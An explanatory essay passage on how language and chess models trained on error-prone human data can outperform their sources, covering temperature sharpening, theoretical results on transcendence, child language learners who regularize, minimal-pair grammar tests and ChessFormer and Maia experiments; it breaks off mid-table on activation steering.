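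Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) observed such a shift directly in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90 per cent of training and left the addresses out for the rest. The finished model, with 1.6 billion parameters, got 54.7 per cent of common-sense questions right with no address in the prompt, 60.9 per cent after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. With about a thousand questions, the small drop for 4chan could be chance, but the gain from the trivia site is too large for that. Addresses made almost no difference to a model given ordinary training, without addresses in front of the documents, so how far a prompt can shift the weights depends on whether training connected the clue with the text.

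A model that imitates a weak demonstrator may still have the knowledge of a strong one. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied a chess model that receives a player's rating along with the position. They chose positions where the model blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. Threats and other features of the position were almost equally easy to read from its internal states at every rating.

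### Why copying the mixture gains nothing by itself

Zhang and colleagues set the problem up so that the context gives no clue about the writer. There are k experts, who all answer the same questions equally often, so each has a weight of 1/k. A reward r(x, y) scores answer y to question x, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(f) is the average reward of a predictor f over the test questions when its answers are drawn according to its probabilities. The learner has unlimited data and can choose any function at all. It ends up with f̂, the function with the lowest loss, and transcendence means that

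R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

Zhang and colleagues first proved that this can't happen at a temperature of 1. By the argument above, f̂ is the plain average of the experts' distributions. Average reward is linear in those probabilities, so

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

If three experts are right 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 70 per cent of the time, because it answers each question as a randomly chosen expert would.

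The result also shows when a model benefits from the first of Cunningham's five mechanisms, which he calls noise. People's answers vary, and the average of their answers has a smaller error than the answers do on average, but a model gets this benefit only if it outputs the average. A model that had learned the answers of Ann, Ben and Cara and drew one of them at random would have an expected squared error of 12.7, the same as the average person, compared with 10 for the average of their answers. Cunningham's description includes this condition, since he writes of a model that "consistently" gives the average answer.

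The proof assumes that the test questions are fixed in advance. In chess, each move determines the next position, so a model that samples each move separately from a mixture of players will reach positions that none of those players would have reached. The theorem doesn't show how well such a model would play over a whole game.

### What a low temperature changes

Dividing a token's score u by the temperature τ turns exp(u) into exp(u/τ), which is exp(u) raised to the power 1/τ. Changing the temperature therefore amounts to raising every probability to the power 1/τ and dividing by the total, so that they add up to 1 again:

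p_τ(y|x) = p(y|x)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′|x)^(1/τ), with the sum over all answers y′.

Zhang and colleagues' theory uses exp(p/τ) where the usual temperature formula has p^(1/τ). At a temperature of 1, their version turns a 70/30 split into roughly 60/40, and even at 0.5 it gives the leading answer only 69 per cent. Their theorems hold under either formula, because both put all the probability on the most probable answer as τ approaches 0, but intermediate temperatures aren't comparable between the two. In their chess experiments, they treat 1 as the setting that leaves the distribution unchanged, which is true only of the usual formula. The figures below also use the usual formula.

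Let f̂_max be the predictor that always outputs the most probable answer. By the second theorem, the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if f̂_max beats the best expert. As the temperature falls, the model's reward approaches that of f̂_max, so if f̂_max is strictly better than every expert, the model is too at a low enough temperature.

If every question has two possible answers and writers are right 70 per cent of the time on each, the model is also right 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it is right 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84 per cent, of the time. At 0 it is always right, because the writers all had the information and their mistakes were spread thinly enough that the right answer was the more common one on every question.

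A model can outperform its source even when it learns from only one person. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best one. With four options and ρ = 0.9, the expert gives the right answer 32.5 per cent of the time and each wrong answer 22.5 per cent of the time. A model with enough data would learn these frequencies, and at a temperature near 0 it would always give the most common answer, which is the right one. Like Chomsky's ideal speaker, the model would be free of the lapses of someone who already has the knowledge.

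A group can also be right where each member is usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who each give the right answer 45 per cent of the time. The other 55 per cent of the time, the first gives wrong answer A and the second gives wrong answer B. Keeping only each expert's most frequent answer would make both experts always wrong. In their pooled text, the right answer appears 45 per cent of the time and each wrong answer 27.5 per cent, so a model trained on that text and sampled at a temperature near 0 gives the right answer.

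Their last theorem extends this to experts in complementary fields. For example, five experts might each be perfect in one of five equally common fields and guess evenly among four options in the rest. Each is then right 40 per cent of the time overall. On any question, the one expert who knows the answer contributes 20 per cent of the pooled answers, all of them correct. The other experts' guesses make up the remaining 80 per cent and are spread evenly, adding 20 per cent to each option. The right answer therefore gets 40 per cent and each wrong one gets 20, so at a temperature near 0 the model is right in every field.

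### When the mistakes are shared

That example depends on the four outsiders guessing at random. If they all believe the same wrong answer, that answer makes up 80 per cent of the pooled text, and a low temperature makes the model give it every time.

Shared error can cancel the gain even when it affects only some questions. Suppose writers are right 70 per cent of the time on 40 per cent of the questions, but share a misconception about the other 60 per cent and are right only 40 per cent of the time on those. The table compares them with the writers who were right 70 per cent of the time on all questions.

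| Temperature | Right 70% of the time on every question | Misconception on 60% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 49% |
| 0 | 100% | 40% |

At a temperature of 1, the second model is right 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 52 per cent of the time, the same as its writers. At a temperature of 0, it gets every question in the first group right and every question in the second group wrong, so it is right 40 per cent of the time. With these accuracies, a temperature of 0 beats a temperature of 1 only if the misconception affects fewer than three questions in seven.

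The Marquis de Condorcet proved the classic version of this result in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. With 101 jurors who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the figure is about 2 per cent. Dietrich and List object in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real jurors' votes aren't independent given the truth, because the jurors all saw the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. Adding writers doesn't help either if they all copied a false claim from the same encyclopedia.

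Asking the model many times and taking a vote doesn't help either if the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in this case, the vote settles on a wrong answer as the number of sampled answers grows.

Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest that pretrained models seldom do as badly as the example in the second column, at least on trivia and school mathematics. The model in that example is always wrong when it puts 60 per cent on the misconception, whereas a calibrated model is right 60 per cent of the time when it gives an answer that probability. If a calibrated model puts 60 per cent on one of two possible answers, always giving that answer scores 60 per cent, while sampling at a temperature of 1 scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. A low temperature therefore helps a calibrated model on average, though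 it also makes the model repeat the wrong answer on the other 40 per cent of those questions. Scoring higher than at a temperature of 1 means beating the average writer, but the best writer may still do better than the model.

### Writers who keep to what they know

Zhang and colleagues remarked that a gain might be possible without a low temperature if experts didn't all answer the same questions equally often. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took up that case in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, which distinguishes three modes of transcendence. In skill denoising, everyone writes about the same things and the model removes their scattered mistakes, as above. In skill selection, people write mostly about what they know, and the model imitates whoever is likely to be writing on the topic. In skill generalization, the model answers questions that appear nowhere in its training text.

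Selection works through the weights g(i|x), which here depend on the topic of the question. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent in the other's. On a test split evenly between law and medicine, each is right 70 per cent of the time. If each wrote 90 per cent of the text about their own field and the other wrote the rest, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86 per cent, of the time in both fields. This is better than either expert, but worse than the 90 per cent achieved by taking every legal question to the lawyer and every medical one to the doctor.

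The gain disappears if both write equally about everything, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 is 70 per cent. If each wrote 90 per cent of the text in the *other's* field, the model would score 54 per cent, worse than either writer. Cunningham calls this mechanism specialization and notes that it works as long as those who write most about a subject know most about it. He suspects that those who write most about conspiracy theories and partisan politics know least about them. A model that answers questions about insects like an entomologist will also answer questions about Virgos like an astrologer, because astrologers write most of the text about Virgos.

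For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 gives the condition

E[(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where rₓ(f) is an expert's average reward on question x and E is the average over test questions. Roughly, each expert must write more where that expert is better. In the example the left side is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. To transcend, the model has to beat both a and b, which gives two inequalities, but the theorem uses only their sum. Suppose a is right 90 per cent of the time in the first field and 60 per cent in the second, while b is right half the time in both. Expert a writes 90 per cent of the text in the first field and half in the second. The left side is 0.16, so the condition holds. But the model scores 86 per cent in the first field and 55 in the second, an average of 70.5, while a averages 75. When one expert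 is better in every field, giving any weight to the other lowers the model's accuracy at a temperature of 1.

### Questions that nobody has answered

Cunningham's third mechanism, interpolation, corresponds to generalization. In his model, the answer to a question is a sum of hidden quantities, some added and some subtracted. Suppose the quantities are 5, 2 and 1. One person has seen that adding all three gives 8 and that subtracting only the second gives 4, so they can conclude that the second is 2. Another has seen the same 8 and that subtracting only the third gives 6, so they can conclude that the third is 1. Neither person can work out the result of subtracting both the second and the third, but a model that learned from both people can calculate it as 8 − 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

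Abreu and colleagues analyze a similar case with facts. One writer knows who wrote a certain novel and another knows where that novelist was born, but nobody has stated the two facts together by writing where the novel's author was born. The proof about the lowest loss doesn't determine how a model would answer that question, because the question isn't in the text. Two models could fit every training example perfectly and still answer differently, since one might store each two-step answer separately while the other might store single facts and look up one after the other.

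To choose between them, Abreu and colleagues assume that training favors the simpler model, meaning the one that must store fewer entries. The first model needs one entry for each two-step example in the training text. The second needs one for each single fact, plus a fixed number for chaining lookups. Once the text contains enough two-step examples, chaining is simpler, so the trained model will also answer the questions that no expert could. This preference for short rules is the |H| in Katzir's formula, which he said training ignores. The argument therefore depends on the assumption, and in their own experiments models answered such questions correctly only some of the time. Letting the model name the novelist before it answers makes the task easier, because each step is then a question that some writer could have answered.

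### Priors and tacit knowledge

| Cunningham's mechanism | Abreu and colleagues' mode | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Denoising | Scattered errors and a low temperature |
| Specialization | Selection | Writers who keep to what they know |
| Interpolation | Generalization | A network that combines what different people knew |
| Superior priors | None | A network that finds patterns people missed |
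| Tacit knowledge | None | A search for outputs that people would judge well |

A prior is whatever a learner assumes before it sees the data. Cunningham imagines a model trained on centuries of astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If the model's assumptions suit cycles better than the astronomers' did, it may predict the next observation better than they could. Generalization also relies on a prior, the preference for simple rules, but in that case somebody knew each of the pieces, whereas nobody knew about the cycle. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out such "skill discovery".

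Cunningham says the wording of the prompt would matter. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, mistakes included. Given the opening "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should instead predict the recorded observation, which depends largely on where the planet was. This example is the most concrete version of Sutskever's claim that predicting text means understanding the reality behind it. The argument applies much more to reports of measurements than to reports of opinions. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

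The last mechanism relies on people's ability to recognize things they can't produce. Someone may recognize a persuasive speech but be unable to write one or explain what makes it work. If a model has learned to predict such judgments, a program can use it to search for a persuasive speech by trying many and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating. Next-token training provides at most the ability to predict the ratings. The search has to be added afterwards, for example through reinforcement learning.

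Averaging out noise can be enough for a model to beat the best person for each question, which is Cunningham's hardest standard. When Cara's errors were in the opposite direction to Ann's and Ben's, the averaged answers were exactly right and beat even the best person on each question, although there was only noise to remove. Cunningham is therefore too strict when he says that only interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge can take a model past this standard.

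## Studies of language learners whose input contains errors

The predictor with the lowest loss makes mistakes as often as the writers it learned from. Some children who learn a language from people who often make errors in it make fewer errors themselves, and in a few cases psychologists know enough about the input to measure the difference.

### Simon and his parents

As Newport notes in *Statistical language learning* (2016), only 5 to 10 per cent of deaf signers are native users of American Sign Language (ASL), so many deaf children learn it from parents who took it up late. Singleton and Newport studied one of these children, a boy they called Simon (*When learners surpass their models*, 2004). His deaf parents were his only source of ASL, and both had learned it after the age of 15. People who learn a language that late usually keep making grammatical mistakes, and do so unpredictably,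 using the right form one time and a wrong form, or none, the next.

The study compared Simon's use of verbs of motion at age seven with that of his parents and of children who had learned from native signers. An ASL verb of motion combines several meaningful parts, which show how something moves, where it is and, through the handshape, what kind of thing it is. Newport puts the parents at about 70 to 75 per cent correct and Simon at almost 90. Those figures fit the results for movement and location, where Simon did as well as the children who had learned from native signers. He outscored both parents on these parts, so he passed the best-person standard as well as the average-person one.

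He did much less well on handshapes. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in a mathematical paper also called *When learners surpass their models*, go through the figures:

| Handshape | Parents | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary object in the scene, correct form | 43% and 37% | 59% |
| Plane, correct form | 44% and 11% | 67% |
| Vehicle, one particular wrong form | 67% and 47% | 73% |

For the main object in the scene, Simon's handshapes were on average no more accurate than his parents'. One reason is that his parents mostly used the same wrong handshape for the vehicle sign, and Simon used it more consistently than either of them. He may also not yet have mastered these handshapes, since even children with native input learn this part of ASL late. With planes, however, Simon was right 67 per cent of the time, while his parents averaged only 28 per cent. That could happen if his parents' mistakes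 were spread over several wrong forms, each rarer than the right one.

Simon's mistake with the vehicle sign also suggests that he didn't pick up good ASL from somebody outside the family. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) repeats the original study's argument that a child with a better source wouldn't have settled on his parents' mistake.

Simon is only one child, so his case can't show how common the outcome is or which features of the input produced it. Ross and Newport later found a similar pattern in three deaf children of hearing parents. Hudson Kam and Newport also describe immigrants' children in Stockholm who spoke a more regular Swedish than the adults they learned it from, though it differed from the Swedish that other Swedes spoke. Both groups of children became more consistent than the adults they learned from, and whether this also made them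 more correct depended on which form was most common in their input.

### Invented languages

Researchers can control how often a learner's input is inconsistent by teaching an invented language. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught 40 adults a language of 51 words by playing videos of toys, each with a spoken sentence. Everything in the language was regular except the determiners, small words like "the" that came after the noun. Depending on the group, nouns had a determiner 45, 60, 75 or 100 per cent of the time, and which nouns had one was random. When the adults later described new scenes, they used determiners about as often as they had heard them. In each group with inconsistent input, at least three quarters of the adults showed no pattern in when they used them.

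Adults behave the same way in much simpler experiments. If one light flashes on 70 per cent of trials and another on 30 per cent, most adults soon guess the first light 70 per cent of the time. They are then right on 58 per cent of trials (0.7² + 0.3²), but would be right on 70 per cent if they always guessed the first light. Young children are more likely than adults to favour the more common light.

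The 2009 paper tried the same with children aged five to seven, using a language of 17 words and an experimenter who acted out the sentences with toys. Of the 22 children who heard determiners used inconsistently, 19 followed a rule, with at most one exception each. Only 2 of the 12 adults who had the same lessons did. (Seven of the 22 appear to be the children in the 2005 paper, whose figures are identical, so the two papers are not independent evidence.)

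What the children did with the inconsistency varied a good deal:

| What the child did | Children |
|---|---|
| Always used the common determiner | 8 |
| Never used a determiner | 8 |
| Always used one of the rarer determiners | 1 |
| Invented another rule | 2 |
| Followed no rule | 3 |

One of the inventors blended two rare determiners into a new word and used it only in sentences that had an object. The eight children who dropped determiners may have had more reason to do so than the table suggests, because the experimenter had taught the nouns on their own before putting them in sentences. According to the 2005 paper, only 35 per cent of all the nouns that children in the 60 per cent group heard came with a determiner, so most were bare.

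On average, the children used the common determiner about as often as the adults did. The difference appeared only when Hudson Kam and Newport looked at one speaker at a time. The pooled transcripts would have looked much the same whether each speaker kept to a rule or varied at random. A language model trained on those pooled transcripts would need enough context to tell the speakers apart before it could be as consistent as any one of them.

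A later experiment with easier lessons gave a clearer result. Newport reports that when one determiner followed 67 per cent of nouns and another followed the remaining 33 per cent, adults reproduced the split almost exactly, while children used the more common one about 90 per cent of the time.

### How far the likeness to temperature goes

In that last experiment, the adults' speech resembled the output of a model sampled at a temperature of 1, while the children's resembled output sampled at about 0.3, which turns a 67/33 split into roughly 90/10.

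Adults can also regularize if the errors they hear are varied enough. In another of the 2009 experiments, 60 adults heard the right determiner with 60 per cent of nouns. One group heard the remaining nouns with no determiner. The others heard them with wrong determiners, ranging from 2 that each appeared with 20 per cent of nouns to 16 that each appeared with 2.5 per cent. The first group roughly matched its input. Adults who heard a few wrong determiners used the right one slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, and those who heard 16 used it almost 90 per cent of the time.

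Adults may use the same strategy even when a language gets too complicated. A low temperature favours the most common form far more when each alternative is rare, which could make it look as if they had switched. The last column shows how applying the same fairly mild temperature, 0.64, would change each group's input.

| Stray determiners | Share of each | Right determiner at temperature 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
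| None (bare nouns instead) | – | 65% |
| 2 | 20% | 74% |
| 4 | 10% | 80% |
| 8 | 5% | 86% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 90% |

This gets the direction right without assuming a change of strategy, but it rises too early. Adults who heard two or four stray forms stayed closer to 60 per cent. It also agrees with a control experiment in which Hudson Kam and Newport kept the rare determiners just as rare but tied each to one noun. Adults then learned all 18 determiners fairly well and didn't overuse the common ones. A low temperature wouldn't change the use of these determiners either, because the noun makes its determiner certain, however rare that determiner is in the language as a whole.

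The comparison also fails in other ways. No temperature would make a model invent a determiner that it had given practically no probability. Learners also don't always favour the most frequent form. Newport describes an experiment by Culbertson and colleagues (2012) in which adults learned invented languages with variable word order. Most of the world's languages put adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun. The adults had a prior for this pattern and shifted the invented languages slightly towards it, even when most of the input went the other way.

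It also isn't clear whether children store the rarer forms without using them, as a model does at a low temperature. In the 2005 study, learners rated sentences from 1 to 4. Adults who had heard bare nouns 40 per cent of the time gave them 3.06, and gave 1.50 to sentences with the determiner on the wrong side of the noun, which they had never heard. Children gave the two kinds 2.52 and 2.50, as if they hadn't registered that bare nouns were allowed. But in the 2009 study, children did seem to recognize the stray determiners that they never used. This matters for the comparison because a child who never stored the rare forms can't recover them the way a user can recover a model's by raising its temperature.

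Mandelshtam and Komarova show how the sharpening could happen during learning. Their simulated learner has L points to divide between two forms and uses each form in proportion to its points. Whenever one form turns up in the input, it takes a point from the other, if the other has any left. If the first form makes up a share ν of the input, and λ = ν/(1 − ν), the learner's long-run average use of it is

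1 + (1/L) [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)].

When a form makes up 60 per cent of the input, this rule gives 60 per cent when L is 1, 81 per cent when L is 10 and 90 per cent when L is 20. The rule contains no innate grammar, so regularization alone is poor evidence for an innate grammar.

In next-token training, the more probability a model gives a form, the less its scores change when that form appears and the more they change when the rival appears, so the form's probability settles at its share of the text. In the simulated learner, by contrast, every step is the same size, so the more common form keeps gaining until its rival's probability is close to zero. Simon could have become more consistent than his parents while he was learning, but a pretrained model that has reached the lowest loss can become more consistent only afterwards, through how someone samples from it.

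### Messages and errors

A model could match its writers' error rate and still keep the errors apart from the grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out what that would look like in the probabilities. In their account, a writer has a message m in mind and either expresses it correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is then

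P(s) = Σ P(s|m, g) P(g|m) P(m),

where the sum runs over every message and both values of g. They assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, that errors are rare, and that a sentence with an error usually stays close to the correct one. If ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors a writer could make at that point, then roughly

P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m) and P(sentence with one particular error) ≈ (ε/K) P(m).

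Their example combines "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight resulting sentences are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several. Suppose they do so a thousand times as often, and leave the s off the verb in one of every 200 of those sentences. "The moon emerge" will then be five times as common as "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, does rank "The moon emerge" as the more likely of the two.

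A low temperature makes rare sentences rarer, whether they are errors or correct sentences with unusual messages. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratios, so relative to "The moon emerges", the slip drops from one in 200 to one in 40,000, and the correct sentence about several moons drops from one in a thousand to one in a million. Sampling this way therefore suppresses the unusual message more than the error. It corrects errors without also suppressing unusual messages only if the message is already determined, as it would be by a prompt ending in "The moons". Hudson Kam and Newport also determined the message, by showing their learners a scene to describe.

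The two formulas also explain why linguists test models on minimal pairs. Dividing one by the other cancels P(m) and leaves ε/K, which depends only on the error. Hu and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Within minimal pairs, the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences should rise and fall together, because the two share a message.
- The bigger the gap between the two log-probabilities, the bigger the gap should be between people's ratings of the two sentences.
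- If someone mixes unrelated sentences together, probability should separate the grammatical ones from the rest poorly, because their messages differ so much.

The correlations in the first two predictions should also weaken as the sentences in a pair drift apart in meaning.

They tested this on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, with two pretrained models for each language, the largest of them Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The first prediction held in both languages, with a strong positive correlation that generally weakened as the meanings diverged. Testing the second required human ratings of every sentence, so they used far fewer pairs, 1,883 in English and 213 in Chinese before they discarded the quarter that matched worst. Model and human gaps were correlated in both languages, but the correlation clearly weakened with distance in meaning only in English.

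For the third prediction, they paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at random and measured how often the grammatical one scored higher, which would be 50 per cent by chance. None of the five scoring methods exceeded 75 per cent, including those that corrected for sentence length or rare words. On minimal pairs from the same English collections, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80 per cent of the time.

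The evidence that the models have learned some grammar comes from the 80 per cent result and the match with human ratings. A model that had learned only how common each word is would also produce the correlation in the first prediction, because the two sentences in a minimal pair share nearly all their words. It would also separate mixed sentences poorly, but so would a model that had learned the grammar perfectly. The third result therefore shows that poor separation is not evidence against a model having learned grammar.

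### What critics make of minimal pairs

Evelina Leivada and colleagues had argued in 2024 that people can judge whether a single sentence is acceptable without comparing it to another. If a model's probabilities contained the same knowledge, grammatical sentences would fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it, but no such threshold exists.

Hu and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a threshold, since probability also depends on the message, and that a fair test has to suit the test-taker. Their argument rules out a threshold but doesn't refute Leivada's observation about people, and their own framework suggests an explanation for it. Someone who reads "The moon emerge" can work out what the writer meant, supply the missing half of the pair by thinking of the correct wording, and notice the difference. Researchers could put a model through the same steps by having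 it propose a correction and then comparing the two probabilities.

Ziv, Lan and colleagues, including Katzir, repeat his objections about competence and correctness in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025). He and Danny Fox had also made these objections in 2024. The team uses minimal pairs, where likelihood and acceptability agree well enough, but they add that the usual pass mark is "extremely lenient". A model passes if it prefers the grammatical sentence by any margin, and that preference might come from a flawed approximation of the rule.

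They're right about the pass mark, and the message-and-error account suggests a way to raise it. If writers make a particular error once for every 200 times they get the construction right, a model that has learned the population's habits should give the correct sentence a log-probability about ln 200, or 5.3, higher than the sentence with the error. A gap of 0.1 would pass the usual test, even though the model would be giving the error nearly the same probability as the correct form. The size of the gap would also show whether a model had kept its writers' errors at the original rate, reduced them or added to them. Measuring this requires training text with a known error rate, but GPT-2 and Llama 3 were trained on web text in which nobody has counted the errors.

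Even a gap of exactly the right size would describe only a model's outputs, and a network can produce the same probabilities in more than one way. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that research on the inner workings of models might eventually find a notion of correctness in them.

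## Training experiments with demonstrators of known skill

Chess players have public ratings, and researchers can also create artificial demonstrators and set how often each one makes mistakes. In both cases, they can compare a model directly with its sources, which they can't do with web text.

### Chess players below a fixed rating

Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its members' games and ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports an average rating of 1525, with 5 per cent of players below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000.

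Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion Lichess games played in 2023 and made three training sets, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a 50-million-parameter network on each set and called the results ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each game appears as a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the network learns to predict the next character. It never receives the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

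Such a network can't play far into a game by repeating games from its training data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a very similar network and checked 100 of its games. By the tenth turn, none of them matched any game in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues needed opponents with known ratings to place their models on the Lichess scale. They had three levels of the chess program Stockfish play several hundred games against rated bots on the site, which gave the levels ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and forfeited any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

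At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theorems predict. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass the players it had learned from, even at low temperatures.

The first two models meet the best-person standard, but they play chess at a modest level. ChessFormer 1000 learned from roughly the weakest 5% of Lichess players and plays about as well as the site's average player.

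### A few decisive moves

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Plays the best move | Plays one of the three best |
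|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

The average gain was 2.15 percentage points per move, and a game had about 38 moves. Lowering the temperature made little difference in many positions but added more than 5 points in some. In one example, a single rook move saves Black from losing a lot of material, and a lower temperature shifts probability onto that move. A weak player may make thirty reasonable moves and then lose the game with the next one, so removing occasional blunders can raise a rating a good deal without improving most moves.

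ChessFormer 1000 still missed the best move about seven times in ten. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of a low temperature as denoising, and say they have no evidence that it leads to new abstract reasoning or to solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. A low temperature only favors moves that many players already choose.

### Why the third model stopped at 1500

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000, they suggest, resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble an error-prone 2000. They looked at positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games and measured how varied the players' moves were:

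H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n,

where p(y) is the share of players who chose move y and n is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if they spread evenly over all of them. If half the players choose one of 32 legal moves and half choose another, H is 1/5. The average was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500.

This fits their explanation but is only weak evidence for it. Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measure covers mainly openings and endgames. It also counts a choice between two sound openings as diversity, although voting between them doesn't improve play. They also support the claim with a simulation in which five experts sort points into ten classes using distorted versions of the correct rule. The model beat the best expert when the experts differed greatly and the temperature was low.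 But the setting that made the experts differ more also made each of them worse, so the simulation, like the chess data, can't separate the effect of diversity from that of weakness.

The size of the network may be a simpler explanation. ChessFormer 1300 learned from better players than ChessFormer 1000 did, yet the two reached about the same rating, as if both had run into the same limit. Karvonen's model was also of that size and learned from stronger players, with an average rating of 1690. It scored 64 per cent against a version of Stockfish rated about 1300, which by the standard rating formula puts it at about 1400. (That isn't the Lichess scale, so the comparison is rough.)

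*CHSM8* (2026) reports a larger shortfall. The project fine-tuned a chess model separately on the games of 14 leading players, past and present. Each fine-tuned copy stayed within 40 points of the original model's rating of about 1890, many hundreds of points below the players. Yet the original model predicted 54.1 per cent of the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's moves in games it was not trained on. Many of a grandmaster's moves must be ones that a decent amateur would also find, so a model can match those and still miss the ones that win games.

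Transformers, the type of network in all these experiments, can play much better than this. *Chessformer* (2026), which is unrelated to the ChessFormer models, notes that they have reached grandmaster strength without searching ahead when they learned from a strong chess engine. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help decide between the two explanations, because passing 1500 would show that size was the obstacle.

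### Blunders that players share

Low temperatures had produced stronger play before the effect was called transcendence. The bots that Zhang and colleagues used to rate Stockfish are Maia models, released in 2020. There are nine, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Maia plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to make, without searching ahead, which amounts to a temperature of 0. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a Lichess post by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that each version plays above the level of its training band. It compares playing against Maia 1100 to playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

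Maia still makes a lot of human-like blunders. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind the project, found that even when a person makes a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than 25 per cent of the time. Maia predicts only one move per position, so in those cases the blunder was its top choice, and a lower temperature would make the model more likely to play it.

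This fits poorly with the simplest theorem about denoising, which treats a weak player as a perfect player who sometimes moves at random. Every Maia model predicted players near its own rating band best, whereas CSSLab reasoned that if people mixed good moves with random blunders, there would be no 1100-rated style for a model to learn. Weak people also don't play like a weakened engine. When CSSLab limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could look, even the version that looked only one move ahead predicted players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100.

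In one position from the Lichess post, a tempting pawn move is a mistake, and the Maia models predict that people stop playing it at a rating of about 1500. A vote among players rated 1100 would not correct this mistake, because it is a shared misconception rather than a slip. Voting also leaves large differences between rating levels. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 chose the same move in only 65 per cent of positions.

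The Maia models also predicted human moves most accurately for players rated slightly above their training bands. Maia 1100, for instance, was most accurate on players in the 1200s, and Maia 1500 on players in the 1700s. We would expect this if the models played like the people they learned from with some of the mistakes removed, although stronger players may also be easier to predict because good moves are easier to predict than bad ones.

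### A model that estimates the players' skill

The Maia team sorted players by rating before training, and Jiao and colleagues gave their chess model the rating as an input. Karvonen's model instead learned from 16 million games by players of all levels, with no ratings attached, so it could infer the players' skill only from their moves.

To see whether it did, Karvonen trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. The probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050, using games that had reached turns 25 to 35. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network serves as a baseline because the moves already contain some information about rating, which a probe can pick up even if the network has learned nothing.

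A successful probe shows that information about skill is present in the network, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Karvonen changed the network's estimate of skill. He averaged the network's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added this difference to the network's activity, or subtracted it, while the model played. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, with draws counting as half a win.

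| Start of the game | Estimate unchanged | Estimate raised | Estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
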